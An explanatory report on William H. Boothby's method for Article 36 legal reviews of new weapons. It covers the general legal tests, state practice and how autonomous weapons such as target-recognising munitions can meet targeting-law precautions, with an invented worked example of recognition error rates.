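# William H. Boothby's method for the legal review of autonomous weapons

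## What is a weapons review, and why does Boothby's account of it matter?

A weapons review is a legal check that a state makes on a new weapon before its armed forces adopt it. The reviewers, usually military lawyers working with engineers and doctors, determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use, always or in particular conditions. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs the conduct of international armed conflicts. Lawyers therefore often call the check an Article 36 review.

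William H. Boothby, a retired lawyer of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), wrote *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2009), one of the few books on the law that reviewers apply. The second edition (2016) covers automated weapons, which follow set rules, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human supervision. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Boulanin (2015) reports in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that delegates to those talks repeatedly pointed to Article 36 as a way to keep unlawful systems out of use. How well it can do that depends on what the article requires and who carries out the reviews.

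### What Article 36 requires

Article 36, a single sentence, applies the duty of review to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that publishes the best-known guide to these reviews, takes this to cover the whole of procurement, including the first concept, the testing of prototypes and off-the-shelf purchases (ICRC, 2016). Starting early helps because a designer can still change a drawing, while a legal problem found after production means wasted money. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) links its reviews to three points: the decision to fund work on a capability, the decision to buy a particular piece of equipment, and the day the finished equipment enters service. When troops need something urgently, the lawyers may give their advice orally and write it up later.

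"New" means new to the state, so a rifle of an old design counts as new when an army first buys it. On the interpretation in the ICRC's 2006 guide, a weapon already in service also counts as new if the army modifies it or if the state has since joined a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality.

The article covers any "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the Protocol defines none of these terms. Boulanin borrows the lawyer Justin McClelland's definition of a weapon as an offensive capability that a force can apply to an enemy combatant or a military object. A means of warfare is non-weapon equipment that affects the force's ability to attack, and a method is the way the force uses either. Much of the technology behind autonomous weapons falls under "means". The UK Ministry of Defence lists sights, laser designators, data links and the software that processes target data as means.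 A new tactical radio may fall outside the article, in which case the British lawyers file a "non-review", a written record of why they did not need to look further.

The rest of the sentence sets the test, which is whether the weapon's use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international rule that binds the state. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol confines this question to the weapon's "normal or expected use". Without that limit, every weapon would fail the test, because any weapon could be aimed at a hospital. Even in normal use, a munition with a very wide destructive radius may be unobjectionable in open desert but very hard to use lawfully in a town. The ICRC advises reviewers to approve such a weapon with conditions, which commanders then find in their rules of engagement.

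Conditional approval may well be the usual outcome. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, collected nine governments' answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Netherlands reported that it had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without restrictions. German officials answered that legal grounds alone decide a small number of cases, such as when a weapon is absolutely banned. In most cases, they said, the review provides criteria for a decision that also depends on politics, money and military need.

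### Who carries out the reviews

Each state reviews its own weapons. During the drafting of the Protocol, some governments proposed an international body to judge new weapons. The idea won little support and Article 36 took its place, as Goussac and Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). No outside authority approves a state's reviews, and states have not agreed on a standard for conducting them. Other parties to the Protocol can ask a state about its procedure, but states rarely publish the reviews themselves because they contain performance data and manufacturers' secrets.

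Review arrangements differ considerably between countries. In Britain, a small team of serving lawyers from the navy, army and air force does the work, and two of them must sign each review. Sweden has an independent delegation that includes doctors and arms engineers and handles two or three cases a year. An agency that disagrees with its decision can appeal to the government. Belgium's commission only advises the Chief of Defence, who usually follows the advice, while in the Netherlands the minister's decision binds the armed forces. British reviewers also consider any applicable human rights law, which American reviewers usually leave out. Because states have different obligations and interpret shared ones differently, the UK Ministry of Defence reviews equipment even when an ally has already approved it.

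The Protocol binds more than 170 states, but few of them appear to review their weapons. The most recent figure, in Buchan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, is "fewer than 20" countries worldwide, but it comes from a 2019 article, and the ICRC was already giving a range of 15 to 20 in 2016. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, separately counted at least twenty. Nine of these, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, had confirmed a procedure to the ICRC by 2006. Jevglevskaja added four more (Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland) after interviewing their officials. The evidence for the remaining seven (Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Italy, Mexico and Russia) is mainly what their governments have told other states. Denmark has since published its regulation, but an assurance of compliance alone is weak evidence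 of a working procedure, so twenty may be too high. But some states could also be reviewing their weapons without disclosing it.

By these figures, about nine in ten parties to the Protocol have no known review procedure. Jevglevskaja, who attended the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in March 2019, remarks that delegates invoked Article 36 so often that a lay participant might easily conclude that most of the states in the room carry out reviews. Sanders and Cavdarski, in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), read ten years of states' written submissions to the talks and found little development in what they said about legal reviews. More has happened in voluntary meetings. Britain brought fourteen states together in 2015 to compare their practice, and Australia has convened a series of expert meetings. *Progressing the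 Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records the third of these, at which government experts described how they review autonomous weapons.

The United States is an unusual case because it signed the Protocol but never ratified it, yet its review policy dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. In its reply to SIPRI, the U.S. Department of Defense describes the reviews as a matter of its own policy. An authorised attorney checks each intended purchase against American law and the country's international obligations, including arms control and the law of war. A state outside Additional Protocol I must still follow its other treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that general practice makes binding, so it has reason to check that its forces may lawfully use a weapon before buying it.

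The ICRC goes further and says the duty to review arguably falls on every state, because no state may use illegal weapons. The United States disagrees and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel, the only other non-party known for its reviews, praises them without calling them obligatory. Buchan takes a position in between. The Geneva Conventions, which bind both countries, require states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war, and Buchan infers from this that they must review a weapon before it reaches the battlefield. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it does not cover the research stage and concerns only the law of war.

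### Weapons law and targeting law

Suppose a soldier fires an ordinary army rifle at a civilian who is taking no part in the fighting. The soldier has broken targeting law, the rules on whom and what a force may attack and with what care, whatever the weapon. The rifle is still a lawful weapon. Now suppose the soldier fires at an enemy combatant, who is a lawful target, but uses bullets that expand in the human body. Weapons law, the rules that prohibit or restrict particular weapons because of what they are, forbids those bullets even against a lawful target.

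Reviewers deal chiefly with weapons law. In the American answers that Boulanin and Verbruggen collected, targeting questions generally do not decide whether a weapon is lawful, because whether an attack is aimed at a military objective depends on the facts of the particular operation. But if a weapon could not be aimed at a specific military objective in any operation, it is indiscriminate by nature and weapons law bans it. The ICRC's guide gives targeting rules a somewhat larger role in reviews. Its rules for a reviewer to consider include proportionality, which prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The guide accepts, however, that commanders normally apply this rule in the field, case by case.

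This division of labour depends on the soldier, who can see a civilian and decide not to fire. The reviewer can therefore leave targeting law to the soldier. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody to make that decision at the moment of attack. For such systems, Boulanin adds to the usual criteria whether the system can comply with the rules on distinguishing military targets from civilians, on proportionality and on precautions in attack. This makes the review more demanding, and most states have no review procedure. Boothby's work is useful here because he has written at length on both weapons law and targeting law.

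### Boothby and his book

While serving in the RAF's legal branch, Boothby led the team of lawyers from the three armed services that set up the British system for reviewing weapons. He spent about thirty years in the branch and retired in July 2011 as Deputy Director of the RAF's legal services, with the rank of air commodore. He earned a doctorate at the Europa-Universität Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany, and sat on several expert groups that write manuals on the law of war, including the one for the 2013 Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare.

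Boothby's interest in autonomy predates most of the public debate about it. In the guest post *Bill Boothby on his new book "AI Warfare and the Law"*, he recalls writing a paper on unmanned aircraft around 2007 for the experts drafting a manual on air and missile warfare. The paper mentioned that researchers were working on aircraft that could operate on their own, and the group received his remarks with "a modicum of bemusement". He went on to publish *The Law of Targeting* in 2012 and *AI Warfare and the Law* in 2025.

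Inside knowledge of this kind is more valuable than usual because governments publish so little about their weapons reviews. The UK Ministry of Defence itself noted in 2016 how little information states had released about their procedures. Jevglevskaja names two accounts of national review processes as the most comprehensive, one by W. Hays Parks on the United States and a 2007 chapter by Boothby on the United Kingdom.

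The 2016 edition of Boothby's *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* opens with an introduction, then traces the history and sources of weapons law and relates it to targeting law. Three chapters cover the principles that apply to every weapon: the ban on superfluous injury (harm to combatants beyond what the weapon's military purpose can justify), the ban on indiscriminate weapons, and the protection of the environment. Ten more cover particular treaties and weapons, from poison and bullets to mines, nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. The last three cover civil wars, compliance (including weapons reviews), and the future of the law. Someone assessing a weapon can use the book almost as a checklist, starting with the general principles and then turning to the chapter on that weapon.

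The second edition added material on cyber weapons, remotely controlled and autonomous systems, microwave devices against roadside bombs, nanotechnology and metamaterials (engineered materials that might help to hide an aircraft). Autonomous weapons share a chapter, "Applying weapons law to particular weapon systems", with many other devices. This fits Boothby's general approach of starting from existing rules and seeing how far they apply.

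In a 2015 review of the first edition, *"Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict," by William Boothby*, the legal site Lawfare found surprisingly few books on weapons law as such and called this one "an indispensable source book". The reviewer particularly liked Boothby's care in distinguishing settled law from his own construction. The reviewer also praised the book for following the shared understandings of the leading militaries, and contrasted these with the "sometimes woefully ignorant" interpretations of some advocacy groups. Members of those groups would presumably consider the same trait a bias. The second edition was also well received, more as a reference work for officials and treaty negotiators than as a book for students. The main complaint was that Boothby sets out the law as it stands and says little about what it should become or how much morality should count in judging a weapon,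 although by then delegates in Geneva were regularly raising moral objections to autonomous weapons.

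## What does Boothby ask of any new weapon?

Boothby asks the same few questions of every weapon, whether it is a bullet, a computer worm or a missile that destroys satellites. *Space Weapons and the Law* (Boothby, 2017) sets them out in order. The reviewer first asks whether the weapon is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and then whether it is indiscriminate by nature. The reviewer next considers the rules on the natural environment, which vary with the treaties the state has joined, and finally the rules on particular kinds of weapon, such as poison or blinding lasers. Boothby used the same order in a 2016 talk, printed in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017).

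The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) reverses Boothby's order, advising reviewers to look for a specific ban first and to turn to the general principles only if they find none. A reviewer who answers every question should reach the same result either way, but the ICRC's order can save work. For example, a state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention does not need to weigh the suffering that a nerve gas causes. Unlike Boothby's list, the guide also has a final step for weapons that no existing rule covers, in which the reviewer considers the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

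### Superfluous injury

Armies use weapons to injure people, so severe injury alone cannot make a weapon unlawful. The reviewer has to compare the injury with something, and Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I does not specify what. Boothby reasons that armies use weapons to gain a military advantage, so the reviewer should compare the pattern of injury that the weapon causes in its normal, intended use with the advantage it generally brings in the role its makers intended. The weapon fails if the injury it inevitably causes in that use is out of proportion to the advantage.

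In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, Boothby (2013) finds the clearest statement of this test in the first U.S. Department of Defense directive on weapons reviews. Under the directive, a weapon fails only if the injury it causes is "manifestly disproportionate" to its military effectiveness, and the reviewer must also consider comparable lawful weapons already in use. A new rifle round that wounds no worse than existing rounds is therefore hard to fault. Boothby admits that suffering and military usefulness are difficult to measure and compare. Comparing new weapons with existing ones makes this easier, but it can also allow new weapons to cause terrible wounds if existing weapons already do.

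Whether an injury is superfluous can depend on its military purpose. Expanding bullets, which flatten in the body and make a larger wound, are an example. An 1899 declaration bans them in wars between the states that joined it. But Boothby points out in *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts* that such a bullet may stop a suicide bomber at once, and it can be less likely than an ordinary bullet to pass through the target and hit a bystander. The extra injury then has a purpose, so he does not regard it as superfluous. Governments accepted something close to this argument in 2010 at a conference in Kampala, Uganda. They made using expanding bullets in civil wars a crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, but recorded their understanding that a person commits the crime only by using the bullets to "uselessly aggravate" suffering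 or wounds. The 1899 declaration contains no such qualification and still binds its parties.

The wording of the general rule has changed. The 1907 Hague Regulations prohibit arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", while Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause" it. Boothby treats the Protocol's version as authoritative. Read literally, "calculated" refers to what the designer or user intended, so a government could defend a cruel weapon by showing that nobody had planned the cruelty. Under the Protocol's wording, reviewers can use wound data and test firings to check what the weapon regularly does, without having to prove a motive.

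### Indiscriminate by nature

A weapon fails the test in Article 51(4) of the Protocol if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the Protocol requires, and as a result it is of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. This rule is also customary law and binds all states.

Boothby illustrates the first part of the test with the V2 rockets that Germany fired late in the Second World War, which were too inaccurate to aim at anything much smaller than a city. Computer worms illustrate the second part. A worm may reach the right military server and still be unlawful because it then damages civilian machines that its sender never chose. Boothby asks whether the weapon *reasonably* limits its damage to the target, so some damage beyond the target does not make the weapon unlawful.

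Anti-satellite missiles are a harder case. A missile that destroys a satellite in a medium or high orbit leaves a cloud of fragments that may stay there indefinitely and hit any country's spacecraft. Boothby thinks this arguably breaches the second limb. At low altitude the fragments tend to fall out of orbit, as most of the 3,000 or so dangerous fragments reportedly did after the United States destroyed one of its own satellites at about 150 miles in 2008. A missile that works at both heights might therefore not be indiscriminate by nature, since it has at least one normal use that causes no lasting debris. But Boothby adds that the reviewer should consider everything that inevitably follows from the weapon's normal designed uses, which would include the high-altitude ones. He does not settle how many of a weapon's normal uses must be lawful for the weapon to pass review.

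### Damage to the environment

Under Articles 35(3) and 55 of the Protocol, forces may not use a weapon or method if they intend it to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment, or if such damage is foreseeable. The damage must meet all three conditions, so severe and widespread damage that is short-lived does not breach the rule. The Protocol does not define the terms. During the negotiations, some delegates measured "long-term" in decades, mentioning twenty or thirty years as a minimum. Others thought that even the battlefield destruction in France in the First World War would fall outside the rule. Boothby's example of a likely breach is a cyber weapon that ignites the core of a nuclear power station and leaves large areas uninhabitable for a very long time.

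Under the 1976 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), it is enough for effects to be widespread, long-lasting or severe, whereas the Protocol's three conditions must all be met. The negotiators also set each ENMOD threshold fairly low. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" means a few months, or about a season. But ENMOD covers a much narrower kind of conduct, the deliberate manipulation of natural processes to harm another party to the convention, for example by increasing rainfall to cause a flood. It does not apply when an air force bombs a refinery, even if the oil ruins a coastline.

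Boothby and the ICRC disagree about which states the Protocol's environmental rule binds. The ICRC counts it as customary law, which would extend it to countries outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel. Boothby asks about widespread, long-term and severe damage only when the state is a party to the Protocol. For other states, he asks whether using the weapon would be consistent with their duty to have "due regard" to the environment. In his view, customary law protects the environment as a civilian object, which forces may not attack or wantonly destroy.

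State practice is good evidence for Boothby's view. The U.S. Department of Defense calls the two articles "overly broad and ambiguous" and denies that they are customary. Britain, France, Italy and Belgium stated when they joined the Protocol that its new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons, the weapons most likely to cause damage on this scale. Boothby had earlier raised a similar doubt about other environmental rules in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, arguing that state practice might not yet support all of them as drafted. The large number of parties to the Protocol gives the ICRC's position some support, but a state's compliance with a treaty is weak evidence that it would accept the same rule without one. The dispute does not affect most weapons, because very few could cause damage that reaches the Protocol's threshold.

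### Rules on particular weapons

Boothby's last question concerns the rules that states have made for particular weapons. Some of these rules are customary and bind every state, and Boothby counts the bans on poison, chemical weapons and biological weapons among them. Others bind only the states that have joined a treaty, and some restrict a weapon without banning it. A protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military target within a concentration of civilians but allows other uses. In his book, Boothby rejects extending a specific ban to a different weapon by analogy. Manuals written by groups of experts cannot provide the criteria for a review either, he said in the talk that the International Institute of Humanitarian Law printed, although they may repeat criteria that are already law.

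All these questions concern existing law. According to the ICRC, some states also allow their reviewers to consider how the law is likely to develop, so that the government does not pay for a weapon that a treaty will soon prohibit. Boothby's 2017 list has no such question, though he does wonder how long spacefaring nations will go on accepting attacks that scatter debris in orbit. An expected change in the law may be a good reason not to buy a weapon, but it cannot make the weapon unlawful today.

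### Designed purpose and normal use

Before answering any of the general questions, the reviewer must decide which uses of the weapon to consider. Boothby judges a weapon by its effects in normal use for its intended purpose, leaving out freak effects and misuse. In an article in the *New technologies and warfare* issue of the International Review of the Red Cross (2012), he applies the same reasoning to remotely piloted aircraft. He argues that mistaken strikes do not make that method of warfare unlawful, because the test is whether forces can use it lawfully.

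Some treaties already take this approach. The protocol on blinding lasers bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat. The ban does not cover a laser rangefinder that happens to blind someone, although its users must take precautions against such accidents.

One objection to judging a weapon by its designer's purpose is that the stated purpose may be false. An army might order a round "for use against vehicles" knowing that its soldiers will fire it at people. If the reviewer looks only at the design brief, the manufacturer can make the weapon lawful by describing it carefully. The ICRC therefore holds that legality does not depend solely on design or intended purpose, and that the reviewer must also consider how the army expects to use the weapon in battle.

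Boothby asks what a weapon usually does when soldiers use it for its design purpose and in the intended manner. He applies this test to explosive bullets in his book. The ICRC's study of customary law finds a ban on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body, and Boothby criticises the study for relying on the bullet's foreseeable use. Under his test, a round made for use against vehicles does not become unlawful because it might sometimes explode in a person. He also notes that a ban on "bullets which expand" could cover bullets made to expand, bullets that normally expand, or any bullet *capable* of expanding, and he thinks the customary rule most likely depends on design.

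This answer is convincing for accidents and unusual uses, but less so for uses that an army knows will be common. Still, the two sides are closer than they appear. The American wording that Boothby praises refers to a weapon's "normal or expected use", the same phrase that the ICRC uses, and he tells reviewers to consider the general circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If an army trains its gunners to fire the vehicle round at infantry, that use has become normal, and he has little reason under his own test to leave it out. The two sides still disagree about uses that an army can foresee but neither plans nor teaches.

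### An explosive bullet under review

Suppose an army is considering a rifle bullet with a small explosive charge, made to burst inside an enemy soldier. An ordinary bullet usually puts a soldier out of action, so the explosion worsens the wound for little or no military gain, and the bullet fails the first question. It would pass the next two, because a rifleman can aim it, the blast hardly reaches beyond the person it hits, and it poses no serious threat to the environment. It also fails on the specific rules. The parties to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 gave up explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes, and a customary ban would cover this bullet whether the ban depended on design or on foreseeable use. Either failure alone would require the reviewer to refuse the bullet.

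Now suppose the charge is in a heavy machine-gun round, with a fuse that sets it off after the round has pierced the skin of a truck or helicopter. The explosion is evidently meant to wreck the engine or ignite the fuel, and the reviewer can compare the crew's injuries with those from other lawful anti-vehicle ammunition. The answers on discrimination and the environment stay the same. The 1868 declaration is the difficulty, because this round also weighs far less than 400 grammes. Boothby cites the declaration as a treaty whose operative provision was "overtaken by events", presumably because air forces have long fired explosive cannon shells of around 100 grammes. The ICRC still lists it among the treaties that reviewers must consider. A reviewer who shares Boothby's view could pass the round.

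The conditions would then depend on testing. If the round seldom bursts in a human body and the army intends it only for vehicles and aircraft, the reviewer could approve it without restrictions. If it often bursts in people, the reviewer could approve it for use against equipment and forbid soldiers to fire it at individuals. Boothby says the review document should specify any such limits. A reviewer who rejects a weapon can also state what would have to change before a new review, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). The manufacturer of the rejected rifle bullet, for example, could remove the charge, or move it to a larger round with a fuse that only a hard surface sets off.

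## When can an automated or autonomous weapon pass the review?

In some weapons, software makes part or all of the choice of target. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires without operator input. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects them to spread to other targets and surroundings. Boothby thinks such a weapon can pass a review, under conditions that depend heavily on where the armed forces will use it.

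### Automation and autonomy

Boothby has used the word "autonomous" in a wider and a narrower sense. In his 2012 article in the International Review of the Red Cross, he calls an attack autonomous if the machine makes the attack decisions without human supervision. This is close to the American definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

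In later work, Boothby separates automation from autonomy. An automated weapon follows set rules, so someone who knows them can predict what it will do. An autonomous weapon, in this narrower sense, also works out its own course of action, and its individual actions may be unpredictable. *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies* (Boothby, 2018) adds the label "highly automated", which would suit the Israeli Harpy. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) gives the Harpy as an example of a weapon already in use. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours and attacks radars that match specific parameters. The Harpy is autonomous in the 2012 sense but only automated under the narrower definition.

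The narrower sense resembles British military doctrine. In 2011, the UK Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher level intent and direction" and warned that its individual actions "may not be" predictable, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. Kowalczewska (2016) writes in the review *William H. Boothby, Weapons Law and The Law of Armed Conflict* that Boothby's team of military lawyers worked at Britain's Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre. He therefore probably drew on British doctrine, although his career and the similar wording are only indirect evidence. "Highly automated" was also a familiar term in the RAF. Wing Commander Guy Edwards used it in the journal *Air Power Review* for systems that others call autonomous.

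Britain has since abandoned its definition. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, that the ministry withdrew the publication containing a later version of it. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, welcomed the change in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*. Enemark points out in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the American definition covers more systems than the British one did. Under the British definition, a government could promise never to buy autonomous weapons and still buy weapons that find and attack targets on their own.

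Tim McFarland, who has written a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, rejects the distinction between automated and autonomous weapons. He defines a weapon as autonomous if it holds an encoded goal and can act within its environment to pursue it, a definition Jensen adopts. Both a weapon that follows set rules and one that plans its own route can meet this definition. His objection is a good one, because a weapon classed as automated may have so many rules in its program that nobody can predict in practice what it will do, which makes it as hard to foresee as an autonomous one.

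The distinction between automated and autonomous weapons seldom decides the outcome of a review. A weapon that attacks every vehicle with a warm engine is entirely predictable, but in a city it will hit taxis and ambulances. Boothby's 2018 criteria cover both highly automated and autonomous weapons, and the main one is that users must be able to meet the obligations of targeting law, including precautions in attack. Predictability matters more as evidence, because if a weapon follows known rules, the reviewer can work out how it will behave in untested situations. A weapon that plans its own actions needs more testing, especially if it keeps learning in service.

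### Injury, the environment and the warhead

Boothby's general questions about superfluous injury and environmental damage are no harder to answer for an autonomous weapon than for any other. In *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis that draws on Boothby's book, Hughes (2020) argues that a given munition causes the same wound whether a person or a computer decided to fire it. The reviewer can therefore assess superfluous injury by examining the warhead, and can usually assess environmental damage the same way. There are exceptions, such as a drone with a radioactive propulsion system that would contaminate the ground if someone shot it down, but they have nothing to do with autonomy.

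Hughes also considers the fear people feel when living beneath machines that might attack at any moment. He concludes that this fear cannot make a weapon fail the review, even though one could call it unnecessary suffering, because the rule against superfluous injury concerns physical wounds.

Discrimination is a harder test. Boothby remarked in 2016 that precision technology makes new weapons increasingly likely to satisfy the ban on indiscriminate weapons. But a precise weapon can still select the wrong target, so Hughes applies the test to the on-board computer as well as the munition. Citing Boothby, he says the reviewer must test whether the machine can distinguish its intended targets from other objects.

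Recognising targets perfectly would not be enough for a weapon to pass the review, because a machine can correctly identify a tank and overlook civilians sheltering beside it. In *Autonomous Attack* (2013), Boothby finds the rules of targeting more challenging for these weapons than weapons law, especially those that require evaluative judgements. Article 57 of the Protocol contains most of the targeting rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must also cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

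Reviewers can usually leave these duties to the soldier who will fire the weapon. If the weapon is unsupervised, they have to ask whether anyone or anything will be able to carry them out. Article 36 covers breaches of any rule in the Protocol, so a weapon that nobody could ever use with the required precautions would fail the review.

### Precautions with nobody supervising

Boothby's 2012 argument starts from the premise that a machine may be able to recognise a tank. Tanks have a distinctive shape and civilians do not drive them, so recognising one is nearly enough to establish that it is a military objective.

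Evaluative judgements, which involve weighing one thing against another, are harder to automate. Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The military advantage also changes as the battle develops, since destroying a tank may matter a great deal on the morning of an offensive and very little a week later.

His solution is for people to make these judgements before the weapon sets off. Planners study pattern-of-life data, which are observations of when and where civilians are usually present in an area. They then decide whether attacking any tank in that area during the hours of the search would be likely to cause excessive civilian harm. If not, they can send the weapon and confine it to that area and those hours.

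Planners may be able to rely on earlier observation in a desert or on a remote stretch of sea, where there are few civilians and their movements are fairly regular. They cannot rely on it in a crowded city, because a street that is empty when observed may be full of children an hour later, and planners cannot know who will be next to a particular vehicle when the weapon finds it.

Boothby holds that the absence of a human does not excuse omitted precautions, even though Article 57 requires only feasible ones. A government cannot argue that some precautions are not feasible because nobody is at the controls, since that would let an army reduce its legal duties by removing its soldiers. If neither the planners nor the machine can take the precautions, the force must attack in some other way or not at all.

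In 2012 Boothby also excluded autonomous attacks on people "for the time being". A person's legal status is much harder to recognise than a tank, because it can depend on what the person is doing. A soldier who surrenders gains protection from attack, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses it. Hughes discusses a technique Boothby described in 2014, in which tiny sensors would detect the metal of a gun. It could separate armed people from unarmed ones, but police officers, hunters and people carrying weapons for self-protection would all look like fighters. The words "for the time being" suggest that Boothby was describing the limits of the technology and not a permanent legal ban.

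### A tank recogniser under review

The following example, including its figures, was invented for this report and is not Boothby's. An army submits a weapon that searches an area and attacks tanks without supervision. In tests, its software detects 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks. The table shows the average results the reviewer should expect in three places.

| Area searched | Tanks | Civilian trucks | Correct identifications | False identifications |
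|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Town | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Town after the tanks have left | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

In the desert, about 99% of the objects that the weapon identifies as tanks are tanks. In the town the figure is about 49%, so slightly more than half of the weapon's attacks would hit civilian trucks. The software is the same in both places, and only the number of trucks differs. At these error rates, false identifications outnumber correct ones when there are more than 95 trucks for every tank. The reviewer therefore cannot judge from a manufacturer's claim that the software is "99% accurate on civilian vehicles" whether the army can use the weapon lawfully.

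The reviewer could approve the weapon for areas where recent observation shows very few civilian vehicles, and forbid its use in towns. The last row also supports requiring the commander to have good evidence that enemy tanks are there. If the tanks have left, every identification is false, however few trucks there are.

Averages like these can mislead because recognition errors tend to cluster. The software might recognize most trucks without error but mistake one model of fuel tanker for a tank every time, and that tanker might be common in the desert. The reviewer would want test results broken down by vehicle, weather and terrain. An enemy can also disguise vehicles or interfere with sensors. Boothby's 2018 chapter examines how this affects human responsibility for the attack.

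The law also doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't require certainty, and soldiers make mistakes too. It would be sensible to compare the weapon's errors with those of a trained crew in the same conditions. All these figures measure only how well the weapon recognizes targets. Even if it correctly identifies a tank parked beside a clinic, someone still has to judge whether an attack would be proportionate.

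### Can planners finish the work before launch?

Sari's 2026 article disputes that people can take all the precautions before launch, arguing that the duty to verify a target concerns the specific person or object under attack, not a class of objects. Planners can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle the sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

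Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and identifying the individual target. People can do much of this in advance, but the last part has to wait until the weapon has found something, so nobody can complete the duty to verify when they activate the weapon. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete it before launch.

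Boothby's scheme still works up to this point because it already leaves recognizing the tank to the machine. Sari likewise expects autonomous weapons to mainly perform late-stage tasks like this, matching what their sensors detect against a profile that people have defined.

Boothby and Sari disagree about proportionality. The rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so attackers have to verify the target before they can weigh the expected harm against the advantage. Sari concludes that if verification is unfinished at launch, the operators cannot complete the proportionality assessment then either, whereas Boothby expects planners to complete it by then.

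Boothby's scheme can probably accommodate this too, if the planners' judgement is conditional. They can decide that if the object is a tank, and the weapon finds it within a given area before dusk, the expected civilian harm is not excessive. This works in an empty desert, where the judgement is the same for every tank and the machine only has to establish that the condition is true. Planners cannot make the judgement in advance for a town, because it differs from one tank to the next. Sari's reasoning therefore helps explain why Boothby's solution works only in places like deserts and remote seas.

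If the machine mistakes a truck for a tank, the planners' judgement does not cover the attack, because they weighed the harm against the advantage of destroying a tank. The recogniser's error rate therefore affects proportionality as well as distinction. The planners' judgement can also become outdated during a long search. The Harpy can search for nine hours, so it may still be in the air when a column of refugees crosses an area that was empty at dawn. The planners could shorten the search. They could also have a person watch the weapon and stop it if necessary, which Boothby's 2018 chapter calls "man on the loop", but the weapon would then no longer be unsupervised.

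### Must a person make the judgement?

If some precautions have to be taken after launch and nobody is monitoring the weapon, the weapon must take them itself. States and lawyers disagree about whether the law allows this. The ICRC says the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make the judgements themselves, in context. Greece and Germany have said at the Geneva talks that the law requires some degree of human control. Jensen disagrees. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring a human to perform it, and thinks machines may one day do it at least as well as people.

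Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof to show that the person who releases a weapon may already judge very little. An F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather and cannot see it. Other people chose the target and checked that it was lawful, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb guides itself. The pilot neither gathers intelligence nor makes any legal assessment. The example is good evidence that armed forces divide the precautions among many people and machines, but people still made the evaluative judgements about that particular target.

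Jensen goes through Article 57 provision by provision and finds no legal barrier to autonomous weapons, but he does find several capabilities that designers must build and reviewers must test. The weapon must be able to cancel an attack in response to new information, whether that comes from outside or from its own sensors. It must also choose correctly between possible targets when attacking one of them would endanger fewer civilians. The commanders who send the weapon remain responsible, because Article 57 applies to everyone who plans or decides upon an attack. That phrase is also the best textual argument against Jensen, since planning and deciding are most naturally understood as human acts.

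Boothby and Jensen agree that the same precautions apply whether or not a person is present, and both rely on a rigorous weapons review. They differ over the evaluative judgements. In 2012 Boothby assigned these to the planners, while Jensen would let a machine make them once it had passed the review.

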